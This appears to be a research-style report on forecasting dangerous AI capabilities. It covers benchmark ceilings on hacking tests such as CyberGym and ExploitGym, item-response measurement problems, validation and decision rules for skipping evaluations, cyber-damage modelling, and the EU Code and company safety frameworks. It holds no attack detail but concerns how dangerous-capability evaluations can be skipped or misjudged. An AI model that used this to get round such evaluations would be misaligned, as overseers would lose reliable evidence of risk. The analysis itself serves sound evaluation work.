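In CyberGym, models try to crash programs using 1,507 known flaws. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, so it set the ceiling at 95%. It suspects that the true ceiling is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that a crash caused by a different flaw doesn't count.

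The correction for ExploitGym was much larger. Its 898 flaws include some that nobody can turn into a working exploit of the required kind. Its developers estimated that 60–70% are usable, and Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%. Epoch AI reports that its results were not sensitive to the choice of ceiling, provided it was at least 50%. The table shows why with the results of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and includes an invented later model to show why this may not last.

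| Assumed ceiling | Opus 4.6 (15 solved) | Mythos Preview (157 solved) | Later model (45% of all tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7% | 17% | 45% |
| 65% | 2.6% | 27% | 69% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 35% | 90% |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 50% increases the log-odds gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.7, because both models score far below either ceiling. The same change doubles the gap between Mythos Preview and the later model, from 1.4 to 2.8. An error in the ceiling that hardly matters today could therefore double or halve the apparent progress of a future model.

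CyberGym is already closer to that point. Opus 4.6 scored 74%, which is 78% of the highest achievable score if the ceiling is 95%, and 93% if it is 80%. Nobody can tell from the models' answers which ceiling is right until some model gets close to it, so the builders of a hazardous test need to work out in advance how many of its tasks have a solution.

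## When the same test stops measuring the same ability

A test item with a correct answer and no leaks can still mislead a forecaster if it works differently for different kinds of model. Forecasts from latent traits assume measurement invariance, which means that an item has the same relation to ability in every group of models compared. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when equally able models from two groups have different chances of solving it.

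### Equal ability, unequal success

Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1.5. Its difficulty is 1 for models that answer at once but 0 for models that write out their reasoning, because the problem has several steps that are easy to get wrong without writing them out. If a model from each group has an ability of 1, the one that answers at once succeeds 50% of the time and the one that writes out its reasoning succeeds 82% of the time.

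An analyst who calibrated the item on the older group would use a difficulty of 1 for both models. The analyst would then estimate the reasoning model's ability as 2 from this item, and forecast a 5% chance that it solves a hazardous item with difficulty 4 and the same discrimination, when the true chance is 1%.

A gap in success rates is not enough to establish DIF, since one group may simply be more able. The analyst has to compare models of equal ability, usually by adding a term to the two-parameter model:

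log-odds of success = a(θ − b − γg)

Here g is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, and γ is the change in the item's difficulty for the second group. In the example, γ is −1. If adding γ improves the fit by more than chance would explain, the item shows DIF. Leaked answers or a change in how models work can cause DIF.

To match the models on ability, the analyst needs some test items whose difficulty did not change. If every item became one unit easier for reasoning models, their results would look exactly as if the models had become one unit more able. Which description is right depends partly on how ability is defined, since it could reasonably include writing out the steps.

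*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes a weaker form of invariance, called metric invariance, in which only the loadings have to match. In item response theory, this means an item may be harder for one group but must have the same discrimination in both.

### How a changed item distorts a linked scale

Testers replace benchmarks that become too easy for newer models, so a scale covering several years depends on anchors, which are items that both older and newer models have taken. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale. The analyst fits the new models separately, setting their average ability to 0, and gets anchor difficulties of −2, −1 and 0. All three are 2 units lower than before, so the new models' average ability is 2 on the old scale.

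Now suppose the third anchor is an extra 1.5 units easier for the new models, for reasons unrelated to the ability of interest. Its estimated difficulty is then −1.5, the average drop is 2.5, and every new model's estimated ability rises by half a unit. On a hazardous item of difficulty 4 that the analyst calibrated on older models, the average new model's forecast success rate rises from 5% to 10%. But if only new models had taken the hazardous item, its estimated difficulty would shift by the same half unit and the forecast would not change.

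The median drop is still 2, so a method that gives outlying anchors less influence would avoid this error. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) fits each period separately and then aligns the anchors as a set. Individual anchors can drift as long as the set stays stable overall, so this assumes less than reusing every item's old parameters. The approach would still fail if most anchors drifted in the same direction, as they might when a new training method helps with all of them.

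Revising a test can also change how large the same improvement appears. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the time horizons of seven models on two versions of METR's task suite. One doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling time of six months on the old version would therefore be about five months on the new one. An analyst who used old results for early models and new results for later ones could mistake part of that difference for faster progress.

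Seven models are too few to measure the stretch well. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 shared models. The estimated stretch can also depend on the scale used for the scores. For six models that took both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds, almost a pure shift, but 1.31 in percentage points.

### From quick answers to agents

Construct drift is a change over time in what a test or a fitted trait measures. Early chatbots often answered benchmark questions immediately. Later reasoning models write out long working first, and agents can also run programs and search the web. A long multiplication problem may therefore test recall in one model, careful working in another, and the ability to write a line of code in a third.

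Researchers in language testing use the term more narrowly, to mean a change in the skills people need in the real world while the test stays the same. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) gives the example of English exams that measure unaided writing, although academic communication increasingly involves AI tools. Ordinary statistical checks can miss this because the statistics for every test item may stay the same. A multiple-choice virology test could have the same problem if the danger came to depend less on a model's knowledge and more on an agent's ability to design and troubleshoot.

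Drift is also hard to notice if nobody recorded what a test was meant to measure. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, of which roughly 22% had no definition of what they measured.

The general factor may have changed as well. In Krakauer's earlier group of models, four benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, from 0.48 to 0.51. In the reasoning-era group, a second component separated tests of hard mathematics and science from MMLU and school mathematics. Reasoning may therefore have become a partly separate ability, but with so few models the evidence is weak.

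The general factor also tracks different things in different datasets. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, model size explained about half of the main component. In Zhu's newer data, release date explained half of the leading factor, and training compute added little once date was accounted for. The two studies used different benchmarks, so they cannot establish that the trait itself changed, but their results make it risky to assume that "general ability" fitted to one generation of models is the same quantity in the next. Donahue avoided some of this risk in the main forecast for Mythos Preview by using only reasoning-era models.

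One scale can still describe both periods fairly well. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fits a single trait to 40 tests, from MMLU in 2024 to agentic work in 2026. Models with results from several periods connect the tests. GPT-4o, for example, has results on 17 of the 40. Across the tests, the median correlation between actual and fitted scores is 0.88, and the lowest is 0.70. But newer models are better at almost everything, so a single trait could fit this well even if its meaning had changed.

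### Tests across model generations

The most direct test of invariance across model generations is in Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which fits a capability scale to 782 models and 64 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks serve as anchors linking older and newer models. For each anchor, Zhu tested whether models of equal estimated ability scored differently depending on release year, after accounting for scores bunching near the top of the test.

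Nine anchors had enough data, and six of them showed DIF: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and a set of school science questions. Zhu also compared models released before and after each benchmark's publication. Only three anchors had enough early models, and all three showed DIF, including two that had shown none in the test by year. MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, was the only one of the ten anchors that neither test flagged. Leaked questions are a plausible cause, but models from different years also differ in many other ways.

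Differences between developers seem to matter less. When Zhu grouped the models by developer instead, only three of the ten anchors showed DIF, two of them barely. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) also reports that item difficulty and discrimination on MMLU-Pro stayed relatively stable among 122 models when the researchers left out one developer at a time. This is a weaker check because removing one developer's models from a large group may hardly change the averages, even if the items work differently for those models.

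Prediction experiments give indirect evidence. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) fitted several methods for estimating full benchmark scores to weaker models and tested them on the strongest 30%. All but one did worse than averaging the scores on a random sample of questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a model's missing scores were easier to predict when the data included other recently released models. Both results suggest that patterns among older or weaker models carry over imperfectly to newer or stronger ones.

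Zhu then refitted the scale without the six anchors that had failed the test by year. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the relation between ability and price weakened. A model one standard deviation more able than another typically cost about 2.7 times as much per token with all ten anchors, and about 1.6 times as much without the six. With another treatment of measurement error, the drop was much smaller, from about 1.8 to 1.5 times. A forecast of a dangerous capability uses the same kind of relation, with a score for that capability in place of price, so stable rankings would not be enough to make the forecast reliable.

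### The same questions in other languages

Comparing languages can be cleaner than comparing generations, because the same models can answer the same questions in each language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used translated versions of two benchmarks. They fitted item response models separately for each language and measured how closely the order of the items matched between languages, where 1 means identical order. The agreement figures below come from the three-parameter model.

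| | School mathematics | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
| Languages | 11 | 7 |
| Agreement on difficulty | 0.52 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Agreement on guessing | 0.41 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Agreement on discrimination | 0.18 | 0.17–0.28 |
| Items with DIF relative to English, on average | 48% | 32% |

Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, but discrimination barely did. Random orders would give an average agreement of about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven, so agreement on discrimination was not far above chance. Noise in the estimates probably does not fully explain this, because two halves of the model group agreed strongly within each language. Even metric invariance, the weaker form, seems to fail here, because it requires equal discriminations.

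To test for DIF, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, to account for some languages being harder overall. Across both benchmarks, an item's difficulty shifted enough to change the success rate of a model at its level by about 22 percentage points, or about 38 points for items with significant DIF. On the MMLU questions, Swahili had the highest share of items with significant DIF, at 69%. Questions in science and medicine were more consistent across languages than those in other subjects, which is mildly encouraging for tests of biology and chemistry.

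Model rankings transferred between languages better than item parameters did. The researchers picked informative items in one language and used them to rank new models in another. On mathematics, the resulting ranking correlated with the full ranking at about 0.95 or higher under all three item response models. On the MMLU questions, the correlation was 0.88 with the one-parameter model and 0.73 with the three-parameter model. The extra parameters seemed to describe the items better in the first language but transferred badly to the second.

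All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models. Still, translation is a fairly mild change to a question, and it preserved an item's discrimination less well than any other parameter. An analyst who reuses an item's discrimination for a new kind of model is relying on it to stay the same.

### New benchmarks can change the trait

An index can drift even if every test in it is stable, because adding tests changes the mix of skills it measures. For example, an invented index might average three knowledge tests and one coding test. An older model scores 2 on each knowledge test and 1 on the coding test, and a newer one scores 2 and 3. Their index values are 1.75 and 2.25, a gap of 0.5. If the index adds four more coding tests with the same results, the values become 1.38 and 2.63, and the gap grows to 1.25.

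Changing the benchmarks in a capability index can make a newer model seem much further ahead of an older one, even though neither model has changed. The new index may be better for forecasting hacking, but for a hazard that depends mostly on knowledge, it would predict an increase that does not happen. An item response model weights benchmarks by how sharply they separate stronger models from weaker ones, instead of equally, but the trait it estimates can still shift towards whichever skills the new benchmarks share.

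In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis thinks this may have happened to the ECI, which began to rise faster in 2024. Testers were then adding many benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which probably suited the new reasoning models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation, because the two accelerations could have a common cause in the tests. METR's suite joins very short software actions to longer tasks, and models were moving from the first kind to the second at about that time.

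Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the fitted slopes would already account for this and the acceleration would be real. Refitting the index on only the earlier or only the later benchmarks might help distinguish the explanations, but Lewis did not try this because having even less data could hide a real change in trend.

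### A scale without a natural unit

Lewis's main argument is that capability has no natural unit, unlike temperature, where each extra degree is the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on the curve that converts scores into ability.

With a logistic curve of slope 1, going from 50% to 73% is a gain of 1.0 unit of ability, and going from 73% to 96% is a gain of 2.2. With a straight line, the two gains are equal. The same scores would therefore show accelerating progress under the logistic curve and steady progress under the straight line, and both kinds of curve fitted Ho and colleagues' data about equally well. If the analyst assumes only that better models score higher, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

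The choice of curve may not matter much for the broad trend, since Lewis points out that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. The harder problem is that the fitted trait measures success on benchmark questions, and what people mean by capability could be almost any increasing function of it.

Time horizons illustrate the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that step would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, which is large but not absurd. Lewis also found that a model's horizon roughly doubles with every six-percentage-point gain in its score on METR's tasks, so the same results can show a steady rise in score and an exponential rise in horizon.

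The best reply is that a forecast doesn't need a meaningful unit if the index has a stable link to an outcome. One commenter on Lewis's essay describes how engineers list the outcomes they care about and the quantities they can measure, then build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements and keep checking it. Lewis accepts much of this and recommends debating specific questions, such as the number of security incidents, instead of capability in general.

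The reply is right about predictions within the range of past data. If a hazardous test has a 20% success rate at an index value of 150, expressing that value as 2.65 or as 14 hours doesn't change the rate, provided the analyst also converts the fitted curve. Beyond that range, the choice of scale can change the prediction. Suppose two models have index values of 1 and 2, and their log-odds of success on a hazardous test are −4 and −3. A straight line gives −2 for a model with a value of 3, which is a 12% chance. If the index is rescaled so that the three values become 2, 4 and 8, a straight line through the same two results gives −1, a 27% chance, and the analyst needs results from stronger models to tell which line is better.

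The link also has to remain stable, and Zhu's price data give reason to doubt that it will. With all ten anchors, the relation between ability and price weakened by about half between the first 13-month period and the last. Without the six suspect anchors, it grew stronger over the same months. Part of any change could come from the market for AI, but whether the relation weakened or strengthened depended on which anchors were used. An analyst who fits a hazard forecast to one version of an index should therefore refit it before using scores from the next version.

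## Checking a forecast and deciding when to test anyway

Dropping a few suspect benchmarks from an index can change a forecast while hardly changing how the index ranks past models, so a good fit to old results is weak evidence that a forecast will be right. A better check is to predict results the analyst has not seen, under the conditions in which a developer would rely on the method. Even a method that does well on this check will sometimes be wrong, so the developer also has to decide how small a predicted risk must be before it can skip a test.

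### Predicting later models from earlier ones

Many studies check a method with a random split, hiding some of the existing results and predicting them from the rest. This can make the method look much better than it is. Suppose ten models, released one after another, have general abilities from 1 to 10, and each model's hazardous ability is a tenth of the square of its general ability. Hazardous ability then runs from 0.1 to 10. An analyst who does not know the relationship is quadratic fits a straight line.

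| Check | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Leave out one model at a time and predict it from the other nine | 1.0 |
| Fit the first seven models and predict the last three | 2.3 |
| Fit all ten and predict a new model with a general ability of 13 | 4.8 |

The line is sometimes too high and sometimes too low for the known models, but only by fairly small amounts. Beyond them, it falls further and further below the true curve. Splitting the models by release date would have revealed the problem, because the errors for the last three models are 1.2, 2.1 and 3.2, all in the same direction.

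Even when a straight line is the right shape, its predictions become less certain further from the data:

error = σ × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)² / S)

Here σ is the typical scatter of models around the line, n is the number of models, x is the new model's ability, m is the average ability in the data, and S is the sum of the squared distances from that average. With the ten models above, the error is 1.05σ for a model of average ability and 1.33σ for one with an ability of 13. The formula applies only if the trend is straight, and it can't be used to predict a bend.

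A random split can also put one size of a model in the data used to fit the forecast and another size in the held-out data, so the analyst predicts a model's results from those of a very similar model. Splitting by date avoids much of this, but only if the analyst also ignores everything learned after the cutoff, such as newer benchmarks and item difficulties estimated from later models.

To simulate a forecast for an untested domain, the analyst has to withhold all models' results from one hazardous domain, such as hacking, because any remaining scores would reveal part of the domain-specific factor. This also removes the data for estimating the hacking tests' difficulty and slope. The analyst can still predict which models will do best, but has to borrow those values from other tests to predict actual scores. A less demanding check withholds only the newer models' hacking results, which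 matches the position of a developer with an established hacking test and a new model.

### Publishing and scoring the prediction

With past data, an analyst can try twenty methods and report the one that happened to do best on the held-out models. Publishing the prediction before the results exist prevents this. Ruan and colleagues published their scaling formulas this way in 2024, but the time-horizon forecast for Claude Mythos Preview appeared on a page whose date is unreliable. The prediction should also specify the test version, the tools and token budget, and how refusals will count, because any of these can change a score by more than the forecast error.

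An average error of five percentage points is impressive only if simpler methods do worse. Two obvious ones to compare against are extending a straight-line trend over time and assuming the next model will score the same as the last one.

Analysts should check the intervals too. About nine in ten of a forecasting method's 90% intervals should contain the actual result, but it takes many forecasts to verify this. A method whose intervals contain the result only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of doing so in at least nine out of ten forecasts. Forecasts for models released in the same year may also be wrong together, since one new training technique can affect them all.

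Very wide intervals would pass any such check, so a good score also penalises width. A standard one for 90% intervals is

score = width + 20 × distance of the result from the interval

where the distance is zero if the result falls inside, and lower scores are better. If a model scores 55% on a test, a forecast of 45–65% gets a score of 20 and a forecast of 10–90% gets 80. A forecast of 30–50% gets 20 + 20 × 5 = 120, so a narrow interval that misses can be worse than a nearly useless one that doesn't.

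### When to run the test anyway

Suppose a test costs c, missing the capability would cost L, and testing would prevent that loss. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, testing saves p × L on average, so it is worth the cost when

p > c / L

If the test cost $1 million and missing the capability caused a $1 billion loss (both figures are hypothetical), the threshold would be 0.1%. If the test caught the capability only half the time, the threshold would rise to 0.2%.

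At such low probabilities, errors in the statistical model matter more than the interval it produces. In Howe's simulation of missing data, 90% intervals contained the true value only 64% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, they were about 1.8 times as large as the intervals implied. The table applies the same factor to three invented forecasts.

| Forecast ability, in stated standard errors below the dangerous level | Stated chance of reaching that level | Chance if errors are 1.8 times as large |
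|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 29% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.3% |

A developer who trusted the stated errors would skip the last test, although the true chance is 13 times the 0.1% threshold. The three forecasts rank the same in both columns, so the developer would still have run the tests in the right order.

Some errors make a forecast invalid instead of just widening its interval. For example, the developer may have added specialised biology data, or the older models may have been tested without the tools that the new one has. Suppose a forecast puts the risk at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that such an error has made it invalid, in which case there is a 10% chance that the capability is present. That adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% to the risk, which is five times the threshold. More benchmark scores would narrow the interval around 0.01% but would hardly change the total risk.

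A good track record cannot remove this doubt. To show with 95% confidence that a method's low-risk forecasts are wrong no more than 0.1% of the time, evaluators would need about 3,000 independent cases without a miss. Anthropic's large table of benchmark results covers only about 300 models, many of them related.

Forecasts are therefore much safer for choosing which tests to run first than for ruling tests out. A developer can rank tests by p × L / c, the expected loss prevented per dollar, where p is the chance that the test reveals a dangerous capability, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and c is the cost of the test. For example, a $100,000 hacking test with a 2% chance of revealing a capability that would cause $1 billion in losses prevents an expected $200 of loss per dollar. A $2 million biology trial with a 1% chance of revealing one that would cause $10 billion in losses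 prevents $50 per dollar. The hacking test should come first, but both are well worth running. If the ranking is wrong, the developer finds a dangerous capability later than it could have, but if it had used the forecast to rule out the test, it might not find the capability at all.

If a developer ranks tests by forecast but always runs out of time before reaching the lowest-ranked ones, it has in effect ruled those tests out. It would also stop collecting the results that could reveal errors in its low forecasts. Running a few randomly chosen low-ranked tests would help with both problems.

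### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted hacking

The decision rule needs a value for L, which no benchmark measures. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect benchmark scores to financial damage. They built models of nine kinds of attack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage, using the equation

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

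For each kind of attack, the researchers first used threat data and past cases to estimate these four factors for attacks made without AI. They split the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task from Cybench or BountyBench, another hacking benchmark. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other scenarios, language models gave the estimates in place of experts. Finally, the researchers drew many random values from the estimates to produce a range for the total damage.

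Small disagreements about each factor compound because this equation multiplies the factors together. Suppose 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by 30%, it multiplies the damage by 2.9, and if it doubles them, it multiplies the damage by 16.

The estimates varied widely. The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert apparently overlooked the starting estimate without AI and gave a value three times lower. On average, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human experts on probabilities, but they were up to 70% lower on quantities. For the increase in total risk, the gap between the two groups could be more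 than tenfold.

The estimated damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two. In the simulated experts' reasoning, AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the most damaging possibilities from the average. Murray and colleagues think both effects contributed, so part of the decrease probably comes from the method. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

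Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also point out in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that data on harm linked directly to AI are scarce. This makes the estimates hard to check. Still, a numerical forecast can at least be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, its builders know they have to revise it.

Rough values of L are enough for some decisions. For a $1 million test, reducing L from $1 billion to $100 million raises the threshold from 0.1% to 1%. A developer with a 5% forecast should run the test at either value, but one with a 0.5% forecast cannot decide until the experts agree more closely on L.

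### Forecasting duties in the EU Code

The European Union asks developers of the most advanced AI models for forecasts as well as tests. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The Code does not specify how accurate the estimates must be.

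Signatories to the Code must run light automated tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify. A trigger could be an amount of training compute, a date or a new tool. Signatories must also complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market, even if a forecast is favourable. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for running the evaluations for most risks.

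Signatories to the Code must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose past forecasts were too low should therefore use a wider margin, though the Code gives no formula. Signatories must also update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

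One exemption, which relies on benchmark scores, lets a developer skip independent outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the models, such as in design or tools, that would materially increase the risk.

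This exemption is a fairly cautious use of forecasting, because it compares the new model with one at least as capable and does not extrapolate beyond known models. If two models were equally capable and their scores on five benchmarks had independent errors, the new model would score no higher than the other on all five only about 3% of the time, so the size of the allowed margin largely determines how often developers can use the exemption. Saturated benchmarks would make the exemption too easy to use.

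According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing the Code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories. The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has proposed adding safety benchmarks to capability triggers, because capability tests alone give an incomplete picture of the risk.

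### Triggers in company frameworks

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to put a forecast into a binding rule. Its first scaling policy, from 2023, included a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly. But in Ruan and colleagues' data, a sixfold increase in compute raised accuracy on three-digit subtraction from 10% to 90%.

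Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in December, relies more on regular reporting. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. For models used only inside the company, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research. The policy does not quantify "significantly".

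Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a forecast in its definition. A model can cross it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation. If models' effective scale normally grew ninefold in a year, twice the rate would mean 81-fold growth. Depending on the baseline, Anthropic's estimates of the rate of progress at the time of Mythos Preview ranged from just below twice the normal rate to more than four times it.

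Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists limitations of its misalignment analysis, including that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

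OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also define dangerous capabilities in advance and connect them to assessments. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, companies with such frameworks often begin by comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of earlier models. If the new model is clearly weaker than one already judged safe, they can usually stop there. Otherwise, they test for specific skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, and may go on to simulate much of an attack. A new ability, such as operating a computer, can justify deeper tests even if the model's general scores are below the frontier.

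OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a trigger that would apply much earlier. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss is available before most capability tests, but it does not reflect the effects of later reinforcement learning.

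*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, but has since rewritten its policy. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit on risk, outsiders cannot work out how low a forecast probability must be for a company to reasonably skip a test.

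Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, so they may never forecast a dangerous capability outside their fixed categories. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them. However, Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.
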